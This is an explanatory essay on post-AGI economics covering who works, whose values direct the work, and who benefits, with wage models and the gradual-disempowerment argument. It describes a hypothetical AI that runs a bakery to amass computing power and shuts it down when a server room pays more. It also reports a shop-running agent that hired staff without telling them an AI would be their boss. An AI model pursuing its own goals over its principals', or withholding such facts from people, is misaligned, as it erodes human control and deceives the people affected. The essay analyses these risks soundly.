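# Labour, the values that direct it, and the outcomes people value in a post-AGI economy

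## Three roles in an economy: worker, director and beneficiary

A post-AGI (artificial general intelligence) economy is one in which AI systems that can do essentially all the work people do, at least as well as people, are widely used. No such economy exists yet, and the term does not imply a date. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) uses it for a class of scenarios. The hopeful scenarios tend to be ones in which machines do the work while people decide what it is for and enjoy the results. They assume that human labour can be removed from the economy while human values and good human lives remain. Whether these would remain depends on how three things are related: who does the work, whose goals direct it, and what makes its results worth having.

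### The terms

Economists differ in how strictly they define AGI. For Restrepo (2025), AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. *What Will Remain for People to Do* uses a stricter definition, under which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. A machine could meet Restrepo's definition and still be too expensive to use. Neither definition specifies who owns the machines, what they are used for, or whether anyone is better off.

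Labour is the mental and physical effort that produces goods and services. Most economists use the word only for human effort and distinguish it from capital, meaning the factories, data centres and other things that people have built and use for production. AI systems don't fit neatly into either category. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment (2025)* classes AGI as capital because firms own and deploy it, pay it no wage, and have to maintain it like other machinery. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI (2025)* distinguishes "AGI labor", an autonomous system in a role that a person used to fill, from "AGI capital", an autonomous asset that raises productivity and allocates resources. It also questions whether effort without subjective agency is labour. Much of this debate is about who owns AI systems and who receives the income. For the question of whose values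 the work serves, it is simpler to count effort as labour whether a person or an AI system supplies it. An AI system that kneads dough is then doing labour, even though it is also somebody's capital.

Directing values are the goals that determine which work gets done and how. They can belong to a person, a group or a machine, but not necessarily to whoever gives the orders. A foreman, for example, passes on orders that serve the owner's goals. The valued outcome is the result that makes the work worth doing, as judged by those whose good counts. For a bakery, that is something like the town having good bread, though for some bakers it also includes having baked the bread.

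Economists use a utility function to represent a person's preferences. It gives each situation a number, and situations the person prefers get higher numbers. In its basic form, the function only ranks situations and does not measure pleasure. Whoever writes the function decides what a situation includes. One customer's function might cover only the bread on his table, while another's might also cover the hours he works and whether a person or a machine baked the bread. If the second customer would rank breads the same way regardless of who or what baked them, his preferences have a property called separability, which has an exact mathematical definition.

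### One bakery, four ways of running it

| Arrangement | Who works | Whose values direct | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker working for herself | The baker | The baker's | The baker and her customers |
| Employees under an owner | The employees | The owner's | The owner, the employees (through wages) and the customers |
| AI labour directed by people for people | AI systems | Those of the people in charge | Whoever has a claim on the bread or the income |
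| AI labour directed by AI goals | AI systems | Those of the AI systems | People, but only where their good happens to serve the AI goals |

A baker who works for herself gets up at three, makes rye because she thinks it is better bread, and lives on what she earns. She can only sell bread that people will buy, but within that limit her values determine what she bakes. If she also enjoys the work and being the town's baker, she gets those benefits without anyone having to arrange them for her.

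When a bakery's owner hires bakers, they make the bread and the owner decides what bread to make. The owner may want to make a profit or to bake the best rye in the county. The employees don't choose the product, but they are paid, and they keep some influence over the bakery because they can object, work slowly or quit.

If AI systems replace the employees and do the baking, flour orders and accounts, the owner can stay, or a cooperative or the town council can take over. Even if an AI system manages the bakery day to day, people still direct it as long as the system pursues goals that people set and can change. The bigger change is in who benefits. Nobody earns a wage there any more, so the benefits depend on ownership, public rules and the price of bread, and someone with no shares and no other income can't afford a loaf.

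The last arrangement can use the same ovens and the same robots. Suppose the system running them is trying to build up its own stock of computing power, and the bakery pays for it. The bread may be excellent for as long as excellent bread earns the most. On the morning when the building would earn more as a server room, the baking stops, and nobody in the town has a say. Up to that morning a customer might find no difference at all between these loaves and the ones from a bakery that people direct. (If AI systems can themselves fare well or badly, they might belong among the beneficiaries, which is a separate and unsettled matter.)

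A bakery could also drift from serving people to serving AI goals without anybody choosing it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) helps explain how. Perrier argues that standard welfare economics assumes that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare counts. An AI system that acts as a tool is consistent with this assumption. An AI delegate breaks it by choosing on a person's behalf while pursuing an objective that may not match that person's good. Delegates can also instruct other delegates. Perrier calculates the gap between the last delegate's objective and the person's welfare by adding up the gaps that open at each handover. Some of those gaps could cancel out, but nothing guarantees that they will.

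### Why the roles are easy to confuse

Today people fill all three roles, and often the same people fill all of them. The baker's customers also work, and some own shares in a flour company through a pension. Ruan notes that wages have given most households their claim on what the economy produces, while occupations supplied status, identity and routine. Working and benefiting have gone together for so long that it is hard to see them as separate. Ordinary speech can also obscure the differences between roles, since "the baker feeds the town" could describe the person at the oven, the person who owns the business, or one woman who is both.

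These roles have been divided before, though only among people. Berle and Means (1932), in their chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, distinguish having interests in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting with respect to it. Before the industrial revolution, owner-workers did all three. During the nineteenth century, hired managers took over much of the acting. In the large corporation, shareholders lost the power as well and kept only their interests. *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (Means, 1931) gives the example of a child who owns a business and has a large interest in it but almost no power over it.

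Berle and Means also show why this matters to the person left with only the interest. Suppose the people who control a company own 60 per cent of its stock and make $1 million at the company's expense by selling it some property. Their share of the company's loss is $600,000, so they still gain $400,000, which the other shareholders lose. The smaller the controllers' stake, the more they gain from such a sale.

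This is the nearest precedent for the division into worker, director and beneficiary, but it fits only loosely, because the people who "act" in Berle and Means are managers rather than the workers who make the product, and everyone involved is human. The threefold division doesn't come from a single text on post-AGI economies either, though writers make similar distinctions under different names. Perrier separates the chooser from the one whose welfare counts. Ruan lists four separations that AGI could widen: production from human labour, price from social value, the satisfaction of preferences from autonomous well-being, and output from flourishing. The first is about who works, and the others are mostly about whether the output benefits anyone. Direction is not listed separately, although Ruan discusses ownership and human agency at length elsewhere.

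Some small experiments already separate these roles, with an AI system managing and people supplying the labour. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna chooses the goods and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent hired two people without telling them in the interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Andon Labs employs and pays them. The company also runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) relays that its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then proposed cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

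Fortune (2026) describes the premise of these businesses as having no human decision-makers. That is accurate for choices such as which candles to stock, but misleading about whose values direct the work. People at Andon Labs wanted to find out what happens when an AI runs a shop. They helped to sign the lease, and they pay the wages. The agent makes its choices within a purpose that people gave it, so the shop is closer to the bakery that people direct than to the one that serves AI goals. In an interview with Sherwood News, the agent's answers included "I own and operate Andon Market". This is weak evidence of who legally owns the shop, but people similarly confuse running something with owning it.

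### Three claims inside one assumption

The hopeful picture depends on human values keeping their content and force, and still being satisfied, when people do none of the work. This detachment assumption is often made without argument, as part of the set-up. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, for instance, models people who consume two goods, one from capital and one from human labour. With enough capital, they can get close to ten units of utility without consuming any labour, and labour can add at most one more. The simplification seems reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to study labour's share of income. But it treats labour only as something people consume, and leaves out how working affects the worker and who directs the capital.

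Three claims sit inside the assumption, about control, valuation and formation, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The control claim is that people can go on directing work they do not do. In the bakery, the town can still ask for rye and get it, or have the ovens shut off, long after the last human baker has retired. This could fail because the AI systems pursue something else, because people no longer know enough to give sensible instructions, or because those who hold power have less reason to listen to them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay by L Rudolf L, supports the third possibility, arguing that AI that replaces labour makes people matter less to production and so weakens society's incentives to care about them. The townspeople could lose control in this way even if bread were worth as much as ever and they still wanted rye.

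According to the valuation claim, results keep their worth whoever produces them. Industrial goods are the best evidence for it. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that capitalism produced the commodity form, in which a product's value lies in the product and not in whoever made it. This seems right for tables, but a buyer who doesn't care which stranger made a table might still care whether a person made it, and few parents would swap a cake their daughter baked for an identical one from a machine. The claim also has to hold for the producer. If part of what a baker valued was baking well, a robot's perfect loaf leaves out part of the valued outcome, and making the robot more obedient would not restore it.

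The remaining claim, formation, is that the values themselves stay the same. Work can shape values, as when someone who has kneaded dough for twenty years develops views about crust. Imagine a town where nobody has baked, or held any job, for two generations. The machines do whatever people ask, and people enjoy the results without caring who made them, so control and valuation both hold. But what people ask for may have changed, and perhaps nobody asks for rye any more. Not every change in values is a loss, and it is hard to say whether this one is, because the people who would have to judge are the ones whose values changed, and by their own standards things are fine.

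AI systems could also change people's wants more directly. Ruan warns of systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, and Perrier holds that satisfying an induced preference is not worth the same to a person as satisfying one she formed herself. Such influence could reach people with full-time jobs as easily as people with none, so evidence of it would not show that giving up work changes what people value.

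## Who does the work when AI can do all of it

Economists have studied the worker's role more closely than the director's or the beneficiary's. They usually break jobs into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one at lower cost. *What Will Remain for People to Do* points out that robots can already fold laundry better than people, but a human cleaner is so much cheaper that it makes sense to hire one. With AGI, machines can do every task, so who does the work depends mostly on cost.

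### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this method to the extreme case. People and computers can both supply each kind of work, and their contributions add up:

work done = human hours + (compute used ÷ compute needed to match one human hour)

Compute means computing power and, for physical work, Restrepo also includes the energy that computers need to control machines. If 100 units of compute can do an hour of bookkeeping, then five hours from a human bookkeeper plus 1,000 units of compute give a bakery fifteen hours of bookkeeping. A production function then turns the quantities of all kinds of work into output. Restrepo assumes little about this function, mainly that more work of any kind yields more output and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

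The model has two premises. One is AGI itself: for every kind of work, the compute needed to match a human hour falls to some finite amount. The other is that the economy's total compute keeps growing without limit. Therapy and nursing get no exemption. Restrepo accepts that a machine may lack the human touch but argues that enough compute could make up for it, so he gives such work a high compute cost instead of an infinite one. (This fits less well where people want a thing because a person made it.)

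Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. It is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order are probably bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary, and he concedes that academic economics may be too.

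Suppose only people worked on one bottleneck, such as repairing the power grid. The number of repairers is fixed while compute expands everything else, so the value of one more repair rises until compute is more valuable in repairs than elsewhere, and it makes sense to move some there. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so in the long run AI systems do at least part of the work in each one. People can still work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because it isn't worth the compute.

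Once compute does some of every kind of work, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

output = A × (total compute + the compute it would take to replace all human work)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. People contribute most by specialising in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replicate. Before AGI, a data centre with no staff might produce nothing. In this equation, taking away all the people removes the second term and leaves the first untouched.

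### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose matching an hour of someone's work takes 100 units of compute, and a unit costs $0.02. An employer can get the same work from a machine for $2, so the wage can't exceed $2. If the price of compute falls to $0.002 a unit, the ceiling falls to $0.20. Better software that needs only 10 units would also lower the ceiling to $0.20, even at the old price. The ceiling doesn't depend on what the worker needs for rent and food. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to match their skills, because otherwise somebody would have automated those jobs.

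The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, the ceiling would fall from $2 to $0.20 in about eleven months. But Epoch AI measured performance on benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, not on whole jobs.

Whether twenty cents an hour leaves a worker destitute depends on what twenty cents buys. If AI cuts wages and all prices tenfold, the worker is no worse off. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute measured in goods eventually stops falling, so real wages settle at a positive level. He also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, which would be more than the rest of the economy lost when they left. Total output would then rise, which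 is impossible in an economy that already makes the most of its resources.

This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo can then guarantee only that the total of wages and land rents will rise, which doesn't help a worker who owns no land. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so some workers can lose badly even when it holds.

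People can keep working at a steady wage while the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, goes to zero. Suppose wages stay at $100 billion a year in total while the income of compute owners grows from $100 billion to $9,900 billion. Labour's share then falls from a half to 1 per cent. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 calculations per second. He puts all human brains together at between 10^25 and 10^28, and today's computers at about 10^21, thousands of times less than the lower figure for brains. We can't tell from his result when the labour share would get close to zero.

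In another version of Restrepo's model, AI does science and so improves technology. His output equation then implies that real wages keep rising, but more slowly than output, so the labour share still vanishes.

### Disputes over the premises

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the first premise for some physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find easy, take far more computing power than reasoning does. If machines can never do some essential physical task, labour can keep a fixed share of income indefinitely. In Bara's example, compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and labour's share is around a half between those dates.

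The half comes from Bara's production function, which gives cognitive and physical work equal weight. The 92 years depend heavily on the growth rate. If compute doubled every year, machines would reach the same threshold in about 27 years. Because machines in the example can do physical work with a finite amount of compute, the labour share still ends at zero. The permanent share depends on some work being impossible to automate, which Bara assumes without showing that any such work exists.

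*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) casts doubt on the second premise, though it responds to a different forecast of a vanishing labour share. People keep adding to the stock of capital only while the returns cover its loss of value and compensate them for waiting. Fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete, which raises the return that investors need. Accumulation could therefore stop with capital taking 60, 70 or 80 per cent of income. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model can't rule this out. Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution between capital and labour would make labour worthless is less convincing. In Restrepo's model, an hour of work can be a perfect substitute for 100 units of compute and still be worth as much as those 100 units.

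The transition could be rough even if the long run isn't. Restrepo finds that when compute is the limiting factor, workers move gradually out of tasks that machines take over. When new algorithms are the limiting factor, wages can fall overnight, because a skill loses its scarcity value once machines can do the last task that needed it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that automation raises wages at first, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, which takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another. This is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee if wages fall from a high enough peak. Scenarios of partial automation are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which runs to 2030, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while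 wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

### Comparative advantage

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) disputes L Rudolf L's claim that AI will leave people's labour with less leverage than ever. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet by his account workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of GDP for at least 200 years. Automation made people richer, and they spent some of the extra income on things other people made. It also gave each worker more equipment and created new tasks.

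Tabarrok's other argument is comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the tasks for which it gives up the least. A highly skilled worker may be better on an assembly line than a less skilled one, but working there would take time away from teaching at a university. The less skilled worker gets the factory job because she gives up less by taking it. Tabarrok argues that AI systems will also face constraints, so people will still do some of the work for the same reason.

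Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose a gigaflop of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care, so the human doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

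The argument from comparative advantage works as long as the AI can't do both jobs. If the AI can be copied, its owner can buy more computing power and get both the engineering and the appointment. The opportunity cost of using the AI as a doctor, meaning what its owner gives up, is then only the price of another copy. If that copy costs $50 per appointment and one AI appointment is worth five human ones, the human doctor can't charge more than $10. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine even if $10 doesn't cover her food.

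Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone gets paid. He mentions horses, whose numbers have fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. Tabarrok (2025) responds to that comparison in *What About The Horses?* by arguing that engines could fully replace horses, whereas people aren't perfect substitutes for AI, can use new technology themselves, and will own the AI systems and spend the proceeds on things that people make. But he concedes that higher wages "are not always and everywhere guaranteed". His point about ownership is a reason to expect owners to be rich, but ownership helps workers only if the owners spend enough on human labour.

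In his slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo explains why the usual picture of trade is misleading here. He imagines AI making all the bread and people making all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread keeps rising while the supply of wine stays the same, until it is worth using AI to make wine as well. Ricardo's original theory of trade allows for this: when one country is large enough, it produces both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. People can still specialise in wine, but they have to sell it at a price set by AI's costs.

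Smith's answer to the point about copies is that as AI makes society richer, people find more valuable uses for compute and bid up its price, so it never becomes cheap enough to waste on work that people could do. It is hard to say how scarce compute will be. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, far fewer than the number of human workers. With efficient open models, it could run billions of agents, and people might not greatly outnumber them.

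Smith has since stressed that good wages are possible, but not certain, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy isn't, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. Smith therefore favours some restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. His case for good wages depends partly on this policy, and it is a separate question whether anyone could enforce it once people had lost their bargaining power as workers.

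### Two principles with opposite predictions

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI labour will be expensive or cheap. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that two well-supported principles of economics lead to opposite answers.

One principle is that there is no fixed "lump of labour". When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. If AGI can do whatever an ambitious person can, it should also keep finding valuable work, however much AGI there is. The chips, electricity and robots it runs on would then stay expensive, and people could still earn a good living. The other principle is the experience curve. When demand for a manufactured product rises, producers build more factories and get better at making it, and the price falls. AGI is a manufactured product, so AI labour should become cheap and pull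 human wages down with it. Byrnes guesses that AI labour could cost well under ten cents an hour.

Tabarrok leans on the first principle and many of his critics on the second. Byrnes argues that both forces operate at once. If AI labour is expensive, there is a fortune to be made by producing more of it. If it is cheap, there is a fortune to be made by finding new uses for it. Supply and demand chase each other upwards, and the price at any moment depends on which is moving faster. He concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. But that contradicts a third lesson of economic history, that economies don't grow anywhere near that fast, and so he calls the problem a trilemma. (He is assuming markets and the rule of law survive, which he doubts.)

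One commenter on his essay pointed out that "high" and "low" need a unit, because human wages could fall far relative to the whole economy and still buy more goods than they do today. Another argued that the race could go differently in different markets, leaving people a few well-paid niches. We can't tell from either reply how the average worker would fare. Korinek and Suh come closer to the second principle. They expect compute to earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, but no more than any other capital once there is enough of it.

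Restrepo's model partly reflects both principles. Extra compute always finds productive uses, so its value never falls to zero, and the quantity of compute grows without limit. The model produces a growth explosion only if compute itself grows explosively, but it doesn't include the chip factories or explain how quickly they expand, which is what Byrnes's race is about.

### Labour or capital?

Economists can apply either principle to AI because it resembles both labour and capital. It can learn new tasks and start companies, as workers do, but factories can make more of it, as they do with machines.

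Economists' choice of category affects what they expect to happen. More capital normally raises wages because it makes workers more productive, as a second oven does for a baker if somebody has to tend it. Tabarrok's historical argument depends partly on this. If the oven could also do the baker's work, adding ovens would no longer raise wages in this way. Albrecht makes a similar point about robots that build and maintain robots, since that kind of capital doesn't run short of workers. The 200-year record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the machines in it needed people. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the same reason for thinking that AGI could break the historical pattern.

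Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, complains that economics students learn to think of AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and stop asking what its motives might be. An economics professor replying to him proposed replacing the old categories with "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", which processes information. A baker's arms and an electric mixer would be hardware, while her judgement about the dough and an AI system's judgement about it would be software. These categories make it easier to see what AI competes with, but leave open who owns the software and whose purposes it serves.

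### The preferences behind the output

These models determine who does each task and what the work pays, with the purpose of the output taken as given. In his slides, Restrepo describes the product of this work as "output or utility", so a single function covers both the goods and the benefit people get from them.

Preferences still affect who works. Restrepo says the line between bottleneck and supplementary work will depend partly on what people in the future want. If a town comes to want rye so badly that the value of one more loaf rises without limit, baking is a bottleneck and machines will take it up. If the town is content with a few loaves a day, a human baker may keep the job at a modest wage. But the model doesn't specify whose preferences count. They could just as well be those of an AI system whose goal is more computing power and which has no use for bread, and the equations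 for wages and the labour share would be the same.

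## Whose values direct work that people no longer do

In Restrepo's model, the output could serve anyone, so whom it serves depends on factors outside the model. At present, these are what workers are willing to do, what owners order, what customers buy, what the law allows and, increasingly, how developers have trained the machines. The control claim, that people can keep directing work they do not do, depends on how many of these factors would still operate in an economy without human workers.

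### Five channels of direction

| Channel | How it steers a bakery today | What remains if people do no work |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' judgement and power to refuse | A baker throws out a bad batch or won't sell stale bread as fresh | Nothing, unless AI systems refuse on people's behalf |
| Ownership and management | The owner chooses what to bake | The legal right, which is worth something only if the AI systems obey and the owner understands the business |
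| Consumer spending | Customers buy rye, so the bakery makes more of it | The spending of people with income from shares, savings or the state |
| Law and voting | Voters elect a government that inspects kitchens | The vote, but in a state that no longer needs voters' work or the taxes on it |
| Training and instructions given to AI | The owner tells the ordering software how much flour to buy | This becomes the main channel, and it belongs to whoever trains or instructs the systems |

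By definition, only the first channel depends on people working. Spending also depends on it in practice, because most households get their money from wages. People can own a company or vote without having a job, but owners and ministers currently have to act through employees, any of whom can object. The next three channels therefore depend on the first more than the table shows.

Workers' values also shape results by affecting whom they will work for. In the essay on capital after AGI discussed earlier, L Rudolf L points out that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Top mathematicians love elegance and top entrepreneurs believe in what they are building, so anyone who wants their work has to offer them a purpose they share. His example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and still fell far behind it. He adds that Blue Origin had much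 better funding for most of that time, though one commenter denies this. An AI mathematician will check routine code for whoever pays, within the bounds of its safety training. Those bounds also direct its work, but the developer sets them.

### Losing wages and losing control

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), wrote a 2014 essay on the most important effects of AI that treated falling wages and the loss of human control over the future as separate events. He expected economic growth to speed up at least tenfold and wages to fall, probably very far. He thought both changes were likely, hard to prevent and good for people on balance, since people who own some of the machines can be rich without a job. He also expected human values to stop being the only goals that shape the future. He considered this more speculative and probably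 bad, but easier to prevent, and he cared about it most.

Christiano was optimistic about the world as it stood because human desire was almost the only thing pushing it in a consistent direction. Asteroids and tectonic plates change the future without aiming at anything. Companies come closer to rivalling human desire, but he wrote that it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30 per cent of the world's resources in pursuit of a corporate mission that no human found interesting. The reason is that PepsiCo is a group of people working together, and the law requires them to act in the interest of other people. An automated PepsiCo might go on creating value for society while aiming only at its own profit. Society could perhaps make it seek profit only where that benefits people, but Christiano thought this sounded complicated and wouldn't predict whether it would happen.

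The PepsiCo example suggests that losing wages and losing control are connected, though either could happen without the other. PepsiCo serves people partly because people do its work, and if they stop, only the legal safeguard is left. A society could lose its wages and keep control if its members owned machines that obeyed them. It could also lose control while most people still had jobs, if AI systems ran the companies that employed them.

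People who remain formally in charge may also be too few to supervise much of the work. Christiano imagined a minority of the world's 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, more than a thousand each, and then 70 trillion. The ratio alone doesn't rule out control, since shareholders already direct companies with more staff than they could ever meet. But shareholders rely on layers of managers, and if those managers are AI systems, the goal can shift at each layer, as in Perrier's chains of delegates. Christiano expected the systems that people left alone to outnumber and outperform those they managed closely. He also doubted that most people would do much to stop this, because they don't care a great deal whether the agents who hold resources share their long-term values.

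### Influence that compounds

In another essay, Christiano asked which values would end up with the most influence. He counted a resource as controlled by a value if its owner used it to serve that value. His model assumes that this year's resources produce next year's, and that whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. Values whose holders reinvest therefore gain influence relative to values whose holders consume.

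To see how fast this can work, take two groups that start with equal wealth. One reinvests heavily and its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other's grows by 5 per cent. After *t* years the first group's share of the total is

share = 1.10^t ÷ (1.10^t + 1.05^t)

After 50 years the first group has about 117 times what it started with and the second about 11.5 times, so the first holds about 91 per cent of their combined wealth. It took nothing from the second group, whose members are much richer than before. But if both groups want the same piece of land, the second can no longer outbid the first.

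Christiano called this model naive and thought the historical record contradicted it. He thought it failed mainly because people are the world's most important resource, and today's rich can't control the next generation. Children don't reliably share their parents' values. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital gets only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income, because most income is wages. Governments tax fortunes, and when the owners die, successors with slightly different aims take over.

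Christiano argued that AI could reverse this. Owners might be able to set the goals of the AI systems they build. Once machines did the work, 1 per cent of the capital would earn about 1 per cent of all income. A succession of AI managers, each with exactly the same values as the last, could run a fortune indefinitely. Taxes might not spread influence as they do now, because AI systems with political rights could vote for their owners' values. Christiano found this plausible but far from certain. It depends heavily on owners being able to give AI systems the goals they intend, and if they can't, the same argument applies to whatever goals the systems have instead.

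The same calculation applies to how companies are run. If checking every AI decision slows a company's growth from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, most of the economy will eventually consist of companies that don't check, even if no company that checks ever stops.

### What people would ask of obedient AI

AI that does what its users want would solve part of this problem, but Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that it would still not serve morality. It would make existing people much richer, and he expects them to spend the extra wealth roughly as they spend their income now. In US data for 2019, the typical household spent 3.1 per cent on charity and voluntary gifts, and most of the rest on itself. He notes that most people keep eating meat, even though many of them privately dislike the suffering it causes. Obedient AI systems may follow the law and ordinary social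 norms, but these permit a great deal. People wouldn't buy a system that worked for humanity as a whole, much as a company wouldn't hire an employee who did.

Barnett grants that household budgets are an incomplete record of what people value. The same people may vote for hospitals and foreign aid. One reader objected that selfish wants could run out once everyone is very rich, and that moral aims would then direct most of the surplus. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. Another reader thought people might want AI that restrains them, for instance by tricking them into sticking to an exercise plan.

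Barnett's argument is consistent with the control claim, since selfish wants are human values too. But it also implies that if control worked through a market, each AI system would serve a particular customer, and customers with more money would get more AI labour. Someone with no income would have very little say, however obedient the systems were.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system rebelling. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. The first is explicit alignment, in which people steer these institutions on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is implicit alignment, in which institutions tend to serve people because they need people's work, taxes or cooperation.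 No society has ever been without implicit alignment, so it is hard to tell how much it matters.

The argument is then that both kinds of alignment weaken as AI systems replace human work and thinking. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may be better than people at collecting those rewards. Institutions also influence one another, so problems in one spread to others. If alignment weakens in enough of them, people may no longer be able to command resources or change outcomes, and in the worst case may be unable to feed themselves.

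#### The economy

Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a person with coffee because she pays for it, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, most people will be unable to pay, and producers will lose that reason to supply what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to shift work from people to AI. Companies can copy AI systems cheaply and run them around the clock, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision will lose business to ones that don't. The shift also speeds up when people expect it, because they stop training for jobs they think will vanish, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

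The milder outcome, relative disempowerment, resembles the position of the slower-growing group after 50 years. People may be comfortable and GDP may be rising, but a growing share of the economy consists of things like computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers stop making goods that only people need.

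*The benevolence of the butcher* describes how owners could stop needing everyone else. Earlier machines multiplied workers' output but produced nothing without them, so owners needed workers, and later needed them as customers too. If 10,000 people owned all the AI systems and robots, they could trade with one another and ignore the rest of the population. A strike would achieve nothing, because nobody would want the strikers' labour.

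#### The state

L Rudolf L makes a similar argument about governments. Since the industrial revolution, a state has needed skilled workers, prosperous customers and enough freedom for science to flourish in order to be strong. Feudal rulers did best by extracting what they could from illiterate peasants and winning wars against their neighbours. If AI did the work, he thinks people would become more irrelevant to the state than exploited by it. Governments competing with each other would then have a reason to move money from schools to AI systems.

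Kulveit and colleagues look at three ways states depend on their citizens. Most states need their taxes, but states that live on oil revenue and similar income, which political scientists call rentier states, don't need to tax their citizens much and tend to be less responsive to them. States also need soldiers. A government can't mistreat the population too badly if its soldiers come from that population, and the soldiers may refuse to shoot. An automated army removes both limits, and automated surveillance could let the government break up a protest before it starts. Finally, states need human officials and judges, who now apply the law with some discretion. AI systems could write and interpret laws too complex for citizens to follow without an AI system of their own.

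Elections could continue through all of this. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and interpret existing ones.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of this argument, and they only partly support it. L Rudolf L's own best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. The real Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the incentives that helped to build them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's work.

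#### Culture

Customs, stories and beliefs have always needed people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits the harm they can do, because a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them. AI systems that create and pass on culture themselves would loosen this limit. An ideology could then harm people badly and still spread. (Culture also shapes what people want, which makes it hard to say when it has stopped serving them.)

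"Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, has been offered as an early example of culture escaping human control. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. This did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread the material, so it is weak evidence that culture can escape human control. The accompanying comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America illustrates the mild outcome more convincingly. Many Indigenous artists now make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live.

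#### Why the institutions may not correct each other

A government could respond to lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on state payments lose their leverage over the economy, and the state gains leverage over them when it also needs them less. The companies could also use their profits to fight the tax. Tobacco companies spent decades using theirs to influence policy and public attitudes.

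### Keeping control without working

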